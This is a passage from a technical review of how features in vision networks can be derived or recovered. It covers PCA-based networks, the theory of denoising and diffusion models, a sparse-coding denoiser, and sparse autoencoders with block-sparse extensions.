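The network then rescales the mixed responses at each location to a fixed total strength and passes them to the next layer. Every other layer also halves the resolution. A colour image has three channels, so the first layer has 27 filter responses and keeps 27 components. Later layers keep between 64 and 512 components. Each layer takes the size of each wavelet response, and this nonlinearity allows further layers to extract something new.

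This objective, unlike whitening, gives priority to the components that vary most. Passi and colleagues rely on a proposal that the main difficulty in later stages of vision is estimating complex features from limited samples, which favours the most variable features. They also chose principal components because the solution is unique, whereas the ICA solution can depend on the starting point. Ordering the components by variance removes the rotational ambiguity, as long as no two have equal variance.

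Passi and colleagues calculated the network from 10,000 ImageNet images. To see what the channels respond to, they searched a million images for those that produced the strongest positive and negative responses. Early channels responded to edges, orientations and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

### Tests with people

To test whether people could recognise the features, the researchers collected the 48 images with the highest responses and the 48 with the lowest for each of 50 channels in the last layer. On each trial, participants saw 24 images from one set and chose whether 24 others from the same set or 24 from the opposite set matched them better. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

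| Network | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on a million images | 38 | 0.96 |
| Principal components in every layer | 35 | 0.87 |
| Untrained, with random channel mixing | 35 | 0.68 |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 33 | 0.60 |

The features depend on building up the components through many layers, since using the components only in the last layer gave a lower score than random mixing. The untrained network's score of 0.68 shows that the wavelets and the architecture already make some channels recognisable.

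The 50 channels had the highest variance of the 256 in the last layer. Even among these, participants responded more slowly to channels with lower variance (a rank correlation of 0.37), so the remaining channels may be harder to recognise. The task is also fairly lenient, because someone can tell the two ends of a channel's range apart by colour or texture without being able to say what the channel represents.

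### Brain responses and small training sets

For the comparison with brains, Passi and colleagues used recordings of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They fitted a linear regression from each layer's activations to the responses in the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects. They fitted it on about 9,000 images per person and tested it on about 1,000 others.

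With networks calculated from only 1,000 images, one per ImageNet category, principal components predicted the responses much better than random mixing. A hybrid network, which started from the principal components and then trained on the labels, did better still from the sixth layer on. It also clearly outperformed a network trained on the same labelled images from a random start, but this advantage disappeared with 10,000 images.

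The regression is a weak test of individual features because it penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. A rotation of the channels doesn't change that sum, so rotating the principal components would give the same predictions. The result therefore supports the subspace and the relative strength of its directions, but not the particular axes that participants saw in the recognition experiment.

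The calculated layers also helped with classification. On miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, hybrid networks needed fewer training images to reach a given accuracy, even counting the images used to calculate the components. Shuffling the entries of the eigenvectors removed this advantage, so it came from their directions and not just from the distribution of weights. In tests with 10 to 100 categories and 10 to 100 images of each, the hybrid networks always did better, especially with few categories.

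Freezing the first five layers at their principal components and training the rest reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas freezing them at random weights reduced it a lot. Chowers and Weiss had found that a deep network could compensate for a random first layer, but it evidently could not fully compensate for five layers of random channel mixing. Principal components, which are computed without labels, therefore provide much of what the early and middle layers need, although good classification still required training the later layers on labels.

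None of these experiments compared the calculated channels with those of a trained network. Supervised training could produce different features that are just as recognisable or predict brain activity equally well. The rainbow results make it likely that the subspaces spanned by the calculated and trained channels overlap somewhat in the early layers, but the low similarity between networks trained on true and random labels suggests that the overlap would shrink with depth. One could measure it by training the same architecture from random initial weights using labels, aligning its layers with the calculated ones and comparing their channel weights.

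## Features of networks trained to remove noise

A denoising network takes an image with random noise added and estimates the clean original. Diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator, start from pure noise and apply such a network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step until an image remains.

This objective suits derivation because its optimum has a simple description that involves no category labels. Write y = x + z, where x is the clean image and z is Gaussian noise with variance σ² at each pixel. Training minimises the average of ‖x − f(y)‖², where f(y) is the network's output. Many clean images could have produced the same y, but the network has to give a single answer. The answer with the smallest average squared distance from all of them is their mean, weighted by how probable each one is given y:

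f*(y) = E[x | y].

To calculate this optimal denoiser, one needs only the distribution of clean images and the noise level.

### The Wiener filter

If the images are Gaussian with mean zero, their principal components are independent, so one can denoise each component separately. Let λ be the variance of the images along one component. The best estimate is then a fixed multiple a of the noisy value, and its average squared error is

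(1 − a)²λ + a²σ².

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = λ/(λ + σ²).

This is the Wiener filter, which keeps components much stronger than the noise and suppresses those much weaker. The table shows the filter applied to the earlier example of two correlated pixels, whose sum has variance 1.9 and whose difference has variance 0.1. The last two columns give the filter's weights on the two noisy pixels when it estimates one clean pixel.

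| Noise variance | Multiplier for the sum | Multiplier for the difference | Weight on the same pixel | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.373 | 0.282 |

Unlike whitening, which amplifies the weak component most, denoising shrinks it most. The denoised output also has no rotational ambiguity, because it has to match the clean image pixel by pixel and rotating it would increase the error. The filter is the single matrix Σ(Σ + σ²I)^(−1), whose eigenvectors are the principal components.

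The Wiener filter is still the best linear denoiser for non-Gaussian images, but it uses only their mean and covariance. Levine and Weiss (2026) prove in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as its training set. They trained a linear denoiser on 1,000 face photographs, used it to generate a new dataset, and trained a second linear denoiser on that. From the same starting noise, the two denoisers produced very similar images, so the sharp edges in the original photographs had made almost no difference.

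### What networks learn instead of their training set

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so the formula for f* does not immediately give a denoiser for them. One could treat the training set as the whole distribution. The optimal output is then a weighted average of the training images x_i, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²).

If the squared distances from y to two training images are 10 and 12, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a noise variance of 1, but the nearer image gets more than 99.99% of the weight at a variance of 0.1. As the noise shrinks, the denoiser's output approaches the nearest training image, so a generator that used this denoiser could only reproduce its training set. Diffusion models trained on enough data produce new images, so they must learn something other than this optimum.

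In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether what a denoising network learns depends on its particular training images. They divided a collection of face photographs into two non-overlapping sets, removed near-duplicates and trained a denoiser on each set. The denoisers were U-Nets, convolutional networks that reduce an image's resolution in stages and then restore it. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000 per set, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, and these faces did not resemble the closest images in either set. A few noise samples still led to different faces.

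With enough training data, the learned function depends on the kind of image and the network, and hardly at all on which photographs were in the training set. This makes a derivation from general image statistics more plausible, but does not provide one.

### Bases that follow an image's contours

To describe the learned function, Kadkhodaie and colleagues calculated its Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. They had removed all the additive constants from their networks, so the output is exactly the Jacobian multiplied by the input. If the Jacobian is symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks, then

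f(y) = Σ_k s_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y),

where the e_k are its eigenvectors, the s_k are its eigenvalues and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The network therefore shrinks the image along a set of perpendicular directions, as the Wiener filter does. But the directions and the amounts of shrinkage now depend on the image.

The Jacobian of the optimal denoiser equals the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy image y, divided by the noise variance σ². Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which those clean images differ most. When the distribution of clean images is Gaussian, this covariance is the same for every y, so the Wiener filter has a fixed basis.

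On a noisy face, the leading eigenvectors of the trained network were wave-like patterns that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. Patterns with finer waves had smaller eigenvalues. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The basis changes with the position of the edges in each image, unlike the principal components of photographs.

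The best basis for denoising photographs is unknown, so the researchers also trained networks on 100,000 artificial images for which a nearly optimal basis was already known. These images show smooth regions separated by smooth contours, and a parameter α sets how smooth both are. The known basis consists of bandlets, which are waves that bend along contours. As the noise level σ becomes small, the lowest achievable error is proportional to σ^(2α/(α+1)), so halving σ should divide the error by about 2.5 when α is 2 and by about 3 when α is 4.

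The trained networks closely matched the predicted rates, and their eigenvectors resembled bandlets, with waves inside each region and along the boundary. Matching the rates is weaker evidence than matching the errors themselves, because a network whose error was always twice the minimum would have the same rate. Still, the matching rates and the shapes of the eigenvectors together suggest that the networks had found a suitable basis.

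The networks also used harmonic patterns when these were not optimal. In one dataset, images of a disk varied only in the disk's position, size and brightness and in the brightness of the background. When the noise is small, an optimal denoiser should keep just five directions, one for each way the image can change (position counts as two). The network kept these five but also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let noise through.

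In another test, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on these images, because it could unshuffle them first. But the network did much worse than on ordinary faces. Sparse coding would have learned the same elements with their pixels shuffled. The denoiser's basis therefore depends on its convolutional architecture as well as on the images.

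Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define these bases or give a formula for calculating them from photographs. They suggest that convolution produces the waves and that the nonlinearity makes them follow contours. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for harmonic bases in convolutional diffusion models but finds that transformers do not appear to favour them.

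### Predicting outputs from local patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the denoiser with the lowest error on the training set under two restrictions that a convolutional architecture imposes. Each output pixel can depend only on a patch of the input around it, and shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount.

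To estimate a pixel, this denoiser compares the noisy patch around it with every patch in the training images. It then averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving the most similar ones the most weight. The formula is like the one for copying whole images, but distant parts of the picture can draw on different training images, so the result is a mosaic of patches that agree with their neighbours.

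For example, if the training set is one black image and one white image, the unrestricted optimum can generate only those two images. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the restricted denoiser can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, and there are exponentially many such patterns.

Kamb and Ganguli gave their denoiser and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the final images. For a ResNet, the median r² (which is 1 for a perfect match) was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on small pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, and 0.96 on faces. For U-Nets, the median was between 0.89 and 0.93 on the first three datasets. On faces, a version of the denoiser that took patches only from the same position in the training images matched the U-Net better, with a median of 0.90. The denoiser also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes,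 such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, its patches are less than about five pixels wide, so it cannot keep the number of legs consistent across distant parts of the image.

The theory needs no training, but it does need the patch size at each noise level, which is measured from the trained network. It also works less well for networks with self-attention, which lets every location use information from the whole image. For one such network on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, still well above the 0.48 obtained by copying training images. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of image restoration and also finds a close match with trained networks.

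### Predicting sensitivity from pixel correlations

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, replaced the measured patch size with a calculated sensitivity field. An output pixel's sensitivity field is the row of the denoiser's Jacobian that shows how much the pixel depends on each input pixel. If this field were the same for every image, the denoiser would be linear and the best one would be the Wiener filter. One can then calculate the field from the covariance of the training images.

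The two-pixel table shows why the field should widen as noise increases: the neighbour's weight rises from about a third of the pixel's own weight to about three quarters. The patch sizes that Kamb and Ganguli measured also grow with noise. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) proves that, for Gaussian images with only local dependencies, the error from ignoring distant parts of the image has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the visible region grows.

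The calculated sensitivity fields closely matched those of trained networks. They were compact spots on CIFAR-10, whose pictures vary widely, but were not local on centred portraits, where a pixel in one eye could depend on pixels in the other. Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the correlations between pixels in the training images with edits too faint to see. Networks trained on these images acquired the corresponding non-local patterns, which is strong evidence that correlations influence the sensitivity fields.

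The Wiener filter alone matched the outputs of trained U-Nets better than earlier theories based on averaging training images or patches. Adding the calculated fields to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the best match. However, a Wiener filter generates only Gaussian images, so it can score well on average without reproducing sharp edges.

The results on shuffled faces suggest that locality comes partly from the convolutional architecture, not from the data alone as Lukoianov and colleagues conclude. Shuffling rearranges the covariance matrix without losing any information, so a network that only learned the correlations in its data should have done equally well on the shuffled faces.

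Levine and Weiss also found that architecture has large effects. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and compared images generated from the same noise. The standard network produced new faces. A network with one more downsampling stage mostly copied the training images, and one with one fewer stage produced distorted faces. Using fewer channels made the images blurry, even though each output pixel could still depend on the same region of the input. So neither the correlations nor the size of this region can explain the outputs by itself. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that training on 1,000 images falls in the transition between copying and generalising, where small changes to a network may matter more than with a large dataset.

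### Why the function does not determine the hidden features

The Wiener filter, the harmonic bases and the patch theories all describe how a network's output depends on its input, but not what its hidden layers represent. For example, suppose a linear denoiser has a narrow hidden layer that computes By, which has K entries, and the output is ABy. Levine and Weiss prove that training makes the product AB equal to the Wiener filter restricted to the K strongest principal components. But replacing B with RB and A with AR^(−1), for any invertible matrix R, leaves the output unchanged. Each hidden unit could therefore respond to a single component or to any mixture of the K components.

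Trained networks provide similar evidence. Given the noisy image and the noise level, a prediction of the clean image determines a prediction of the difference between the noise and the clean image, so the two training targets have equivalent optimal denoisers. Yet Luo and colleagues found that transformers trained on the two targets used different ranges of principal components in their first layers. Kamb and Ganguli's formula likewise predicts the outputs of both ResNets and U-Nets, whose hidden layers have quite different structures.

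Researchers have mostly studied the hidden features of denoisers by measuring them. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined a U-Net trained to denoise ImageNet photographs without labels. They averaged each channel's activations over the image and found that only a small share of the 512 channels in the middle block were strongly active for any one image. Some channels responded to most images, while others responded selectively to patterns such as rectangular lattices, birds on branches or dog faces. Images generated to match a photograph's channel averages looked similar to it, so the averages captured much of its content. *Revelio* (2024) instead fits sparse autoencoders to the layers of diffusion models, and other researchers have used features found this way to steer image generators.

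### A denoiser built from sparse coding

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, connect the two levels of description by building a denoiser whose hidden units are easier to analyse. It is a sparse coding model with an added matrix M of interactions between units. For a noisy image y, it finds the non-negative coefficients z that minimise

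‖y − Φz‖²/(2σ²) + γ [ Σ_i θ_i z_i + ½ zᵀMz ].

The columns of Φ are the dictionary elements, θ_i is the sparsity penalty for unit i, and γ depends on the noise level. The denoised image is Φz. A negative entry in M makes it easier for two units to be active together, whereas ordinary sparse coding treats the coefficients as independent. The researchers trained Φ, M and the penalties to minimise the denoising error.

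When trained on photographs of natural scenes, the dictionary elements became Gabor-like. The interactions favoured joint activity between units that had similar orientations and lay along a common line, like the parts of a long contour. A version without M denoised much worse and added edges to regions that had none.

The Jacobian of this model has an explicit form in terms of the hidden units. If the subscript A means that one keeps only the units active for the current image, the researchers' expression simplifies to

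∇f = Φ_A [ Φ_AᵀΦ_A + σ²γM_A ]^(−1) Φ_Aᵀ.

If the active elements are orthonormal and M_A is diagonal with entries m_i, each element is multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²γm_i). This is the Wiener filter's multiplier for a component with variance 1/(γm_i). The basis adapts to the image because different images activate different units. If M_A also has entries that link units along a contour, the eigenvectors can extend along the whole contour. Particular units and connections can therefore explain this model's contour-following basis.

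The model denoised about as well as a U-Net with a similar number of parameters and no self-attention, and the two had similar eigenvectors. Yun and colleagues think it likely that U-Nets perform the same kind of computation. But performance and eigenvectors are both properties of the input-output function, and networks with different hidden features can compute the same function. The model also learned its dictionary and interactions through training, and it had sparse coding built in, so its Gabor-like elements are not evidence that denoising leads to such features in every architecture.

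In the model trained on faces, over 30% of the units had dictionary elements close to zero. These units received almost no direct input from the pixels and contributed almost nothing directly to the output, but they influenced the other units through M. Disabling their interactions made denoising much worse at high noise levels. Without these interactions, the eigenvectors still followed contours but no longer captured coordinated changes, such as both eyes moving together. Because these units' dictionary elements are nearly blank, only their connections and activity can show what they represent.

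## Recovering a feature basis from activations

A network's output does not determine its hidden features, so interpretability researchers usually start from a layer's activations on many images and look for directions that describe those activations well. This requires a trained network, so it can't derive the features before training. It does supply the features one would test such a derivation against, but it also relies on its own assumptions.

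### Superposition

The simplest feature basis is the layer's own neurons. It fails if the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features: fur, wheels and water. Fur produces the activations (1, 0), wheels produce (0, 1) and water produces (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to both fur and water, and the second to both wheels and water, so neither represents only one feature.

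Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) defines it as the case where activations are a linear function of the underlying features and some feature directions are not at right angles to each other. When there are more features than neurons, some directions must overlap.

Superposition causes little confusion if features are sparse. The activations (0.71, 0.71) could come from water alone, or from fur and wheels together, each at a strength of 0.71. If only one feature is ever present at a time, they must come from water. But if fur and wheels often appear together, no method can tell which case produced the activations.

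### Sparse coding in a hidden layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the feature directions. For a list of activations y, it computes

z = ReLU(Wy + b) and ŷ = Dz,

and training minimises the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j.

The columns of D are the learned directions, which have a fixed length, and z contains their coefficients. Many versions also add a constant to ŷ. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding objective applied to activations instead of image patches, with an absolute-value penalty and non-negative coefficients. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

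The main difference is that an SAE computes all its coefficients in a single step, without the competition between overlapping elements. This makes SAEs practical for very large datasets but less accurate at recovering sparse features. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs cannot match the best possible method, along with experiments in which more complex encoders did better.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) treats SAEs and several older methods as ways of approximating each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a shared set. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering represents each activation by a single vector, principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, and an SAE limits how many directions are active at once. On four vision models, SAEs reconstructed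 the activations more accurately than variants of NMF at the same sparsity.

### An argument for recovering the true features

Klindt and colleagues offer a three-step argument for why sparse coding should find a network's true features. First, training makes the activations a linear function of the variables that generated the images. Second, sparse recovery undoes this linear mixing. Nobody knows the true variables, so the third step is to check the result in tests with people.

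**Linear mixing.** The argument starts from a theorem in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). The theorem assumes that an unknown nonlinear function generates each image from hidden variables, and that these variables form clusters. An encoder network and a linear classifier learn to classify the images. If they reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the encoder's output is a linear function of the hidden variables.

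The theorem concerns the layer just before the classifier, so it does not cover a network's early and middle layers. It also assumes that the hidden variables are dense and equal in number to the neurons. Superposition involves sparse variables that outnumber the neurons, so the theorem does not establish linear mixing in the case where sparse recovery would be most useful. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches.

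They also give some direct evidence that features can add up. In a vision transformer, adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave approximately the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the pattern, while adding the pictures' pixels gave no such match. But features cannot add up in every case. If they did, a blue triangle with a red square would produce the same activations as a red triangle with a blue square.

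**Sparse recovery.** Suppose a layer has M neurons and represents N features, of which at most K are active at once. According to compressed sensing theory, one can recover the features with high probability if M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). With 32,000 features and eight active at a time, K log(N/K) is about 66, so 768 neurons are more than enough unless the constant is large.

However, this result assumes known feature directions. If the directions are unknown, one has to rely on the uniqueness theorems for sparse coding, which require additional conditions on the data.

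**Tests with people.** The last step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. But a network might use features that nobody can name, and then the most readable basis would be the wrong one. Readable directions can also appear when training has produced no features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which SAEs gave plausible automatic interpretations of language models with random weights.

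Klindt and colleagues point out that judgements of similarity also depend on context. Someone thinking of fruit would choose "android" as the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android", but someone thinking of operating systems would choose "orange".

### Comparing neurons with learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge neurons and learned directions in two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images matched the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

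The researchers paired each of 80 neurons per network with one learned direction. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responded to a mixture of patterns, this direction should capture only one of them.

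| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the usual test, if all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly by avoiding monkeys, without recognising what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues thought that their control, the version with similar categories, only partly solved this problem.

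Accuracy for the learned directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), but there was no significant trend for neurons. The learned directions also influenced the classifiers' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, according to a gradient-based measure.

These results support using learned directions, especially in deeper layers, but the neurons were already fairly interpretable. Their interpretability is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that randomly rotating the neurons' axes removes most of the recognisable detectors. The experiment does not show how interpretable a dictionary for a whole layer would be, because each dictionary was much smaller than a typical SAE's and was fitted to the images that most activated one neuron.

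Other evidence against neurons as the basic units does not depend on sparsity. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt's group found that combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than its neurons. Principal components are not sparse, so outperforming neurons does not show that a sparse dictionary is the right description.

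### A dictionary of 32,000 directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used 1.4 million ImageNet images to train an SAE on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without labels. DINOv2 describes each image patch with 768 numbers. The SAE approximates these numbers as a sum of about eight directions from a dictionary of 32,000, and accounts for over 88% of their variance.

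To find which directions were useful for a task, the researchers trained a linear readout on DINOv2's activations and expressed its weights in terms of the dictionary. Image classification used a wide range of directions. Segmentation, which labels each region of an image, and depth estimation used narrower sets that overlapped little.

Some of the features would have been hard to guess in advance. For many ImageNet categories, one of the most useful directions was active everywhere except on the object. The activity disappeared when Fel and colleagues removed the object from the image, so the direction was not just detecting background. They suggest that it represents the presence of the object elsewhere in the image, although it might instead spread evidence about the object across the image.

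The 50 most useful directions for segmentation all responded along the borders of objects. Those for depth fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows and changes in the fineness of texture. DINOv2 had learned these cues without any information about depth.

**Geometry.** Most pairs of directions in the dictionary were nearly perpendicular, as one would expect if the layer packed in as many sparse features as possible. Such packing should also spread the directions out, but some formed tight clusters, and the directions overlapped more than random ones would. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and represented opposite ends of one property. Three features, which encoded the position of the patch, were active almost everywhere and so were not sparse.

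Part of the overlap could come from the SAE's constraint that each direction be a weighted average of real activations, since such averages all share any constant offset in the activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.30 between cluster centres of DINOv2 activations, which fell to about zero once the mean was subtracted. However, a shared offset would not explain the tight clusters or the specialised groups.

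Fel and colleagues propose that each patch's activations are instead a sum of points from several convex regions. The corners of each region are landmarks, such as "rabbit" in a region for animals or "brown" in a region for colours. This is plausible because each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies in the convex region they enclose, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

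They call this a working hypothesis and prove that, if it holds, activations alone may not show which regions were added, because different collections of regions can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of either two triangles or three line segments. To choose between such descriptions, they suggest also using the attention weights and the outputs of individual heads.

### How much dictionaries change between runs

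*Archetypal SAE* reports that training the same TopK SAE on DINOv2 with different random seeds produced considerably different dictionaries. Even when the directions from two runs were paired to maximize their average cosine similarity, the average was only about 0.5. The paper interprets this, as a first approximation, as half of the directions recurring and half being new. But the same average could arise if every direction had only a moderately similar partner.

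Gerasimov and colleagues compared individual directions across 96 SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many directions recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

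Removing some of the recurring directions damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many non-recurring ones. As a group, the non-recurring directions still spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. The individual directions changed between runs while their subspace stayed much the same, which resembles the rotational ambiguity of whitening. However, the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so some agreement between runs is to be expected.

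Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding by Patrick Leask and colleagues that features also vary with the number of directions in the dictionary. Most, but not all, of the features in Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries reappeared in the larger ones.

The effect of the sparsity penalty on consistency across seeds is unclear. According to Brzozowski and Chung, one group found TopK SAEs less consistent than SAEs with an absolute-value penalty, while another group found the opposite. The results may depend on which sources of randomness vary between runs and on whether the comparison includes directions that are never active.

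**Proposed remedies.** The Archetypal SAE limits each direction to a weighted average of activations. In practice, it uses averages of a fixed set of cluster centres. Fel and colleagues reported that this made SAEs about as stable as older methods such as NMF, without making reconstruction worse.

Brzozowski and Chung object that every run began from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. They tested the constraint on a language model, starting each dictionary from random points, and found that it made the dictionaries less consistent. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between two runs was about 0.35 with the constraint and 0.17 without it. The large DINOv2 dictionary used the same constraint, so its stability may also depend on a shared starting point.

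In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung link the weights each SAE unit uses to read activations with the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They report better agreement between seeds for both TopK and ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After some further training, the new SAEs were more stable than the originals and reconstructed the activations about as well.

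Researchers also differ in how strictly they define agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if both its reading weights and its direction match. But even perfect agreement would not show that a basis is correct, because principal component analysis gives the same axes every time, whether or not the network uses them.

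### Features that occupy more than one dimension

If some features occupy several dimensions, one would expect to find unstable axes inside a stable subspace. For example, a network might represent an angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The angle is a single number, but the circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the angle.

An SAE that can activate only one direction at a time could spread eight directions evenly around the circle, which would account for 95% of the variance. Sixteen directions would account for 98.7%. Rotating the whole set by any angle would not change these figures, so separate runs could easily learn different sets. An SAE that can activate two directions at once can reconstruct the circle exactly with only four directions, one each way along two perpendicular axes.

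Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes both outcomes in SAEs trained on artificial data. In real networks, the researchers found something in between, with directions that covered overlapping regions of different sizes. Someone who examined these directions one at a time could label each correctly and still miss the shape they form together.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replace single directions with small subspaces, which they call blocks. They assume that each list of activations x is a sum of a few points plus noise, and that each point comes from a different manifold, a smooth shape such as a circle or sphere. They also assume that each manifold lies within a subspace of b dimensions. If the rows of D_g are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace g, then

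x = Σ_g z_g D_g + noise,

where z_g contains the b coordinates of the point in block g. Most blocks are inactive, with z_g = 0.

**Deriving the penalty.** Suppose that each block is active with probability q, independently of the others. When it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of volume V. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². In the negative logarithm of the probability, an inactive block then contributes −log(1 − q), and an active one contributes −log(q/V). Activating a block therefore adds

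log[(1 − q)V/q].

The noise contributes ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²), where zD is the sum of the blocks' contributions. Multiplying everything by σ² and dropping the constants shows that the most probable code minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λn, with λ = σ² log[(1 − q)V/q],

where n is the number of active blocks. For example, let q be 0.01, σ be 1 and the ball be a disc of radius 10. Then λ is about 10.3, so activating another block is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than about 20.7.

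The exact value of λ has limited meaning because the derivation compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a probability density, which changes with the units of the coordinates. The form of the penalty is more informative. It counts active blocks but does not penalise using several coordinates within a block. As in independent subspace analysis, the axes inside a block can rotate freely.

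Finding the best set of active blocks is computationally hard in general, so the researchers tried three approximations, which they call Block-Sparse Featurizers. The "vanilla" version calculates every block's coordinates and keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths. The "Grassmannian" version does the same but requires perpendicular directions within each block and uses the same directions to read and reconstruct the activations. The "Group Lasso" version shrinks every block by multiplying its coordinates by

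max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0).

With θ = 1, a block with coordinates (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), and any block shorter than 1 becomes zero. This rule extends the soft threshold of ordinary sparse coding to whole blocks.

### Tests of the block method

Fel and colleagues first created data with known features, placing 128 of them in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and doughnuts. Each example was a sum of four features. They matched each feature with the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block reproduced.

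| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Three block methods | 0.93–0.97 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 |
| Calculation given the true active subspaces | 0.99 |

The SAE was allowed as many directions per feature as the feature had dimensions, so its low score was not simply a result of using one direction at a time. However, the data exactly satisfied the assumptions used to derive the block penalty. The test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but it gives no evidence that they hold in a vision model.

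Another method in the same test, a mixture of factor analysers, also uses subspaces but assumes that each example comes from only one. It scored 0.38. When the researchers kept the subspaces it had learned but allowed several to add up, the score rose to 0.88, so the method had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so the researchers used description length to compare methods on DINOv3, a newer model that also learns without labels. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to a given accuracy, including the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Reconstruction was not a suitable measure because it always improved with more blocks, more active blocks or more dimensions per block.

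Blocks can make the list of active units much shorter. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks are active takes about 164 bits, compared with about 497 bits for 48 of 24,576 separate directions.

The researchers required reconstructions to explain 80% of the variance, which was enough for DINOv3's activations to remain useful for classification and segmentation. At this accuracy, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. It beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tested. However, this comparison held the number of blocks constant, so the code with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as the SAE. The number of active blocks was also the same, so the shorter descriptions came from a smaller remaining error.

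The best block size also depended on the version. For the vanilla version it ranged from one to three dimensions, so in some settings single directions were best. Fel and colleagues note that the differences near the optimum were small, and they rely on the general advantage of blocks rather than on a particular size.

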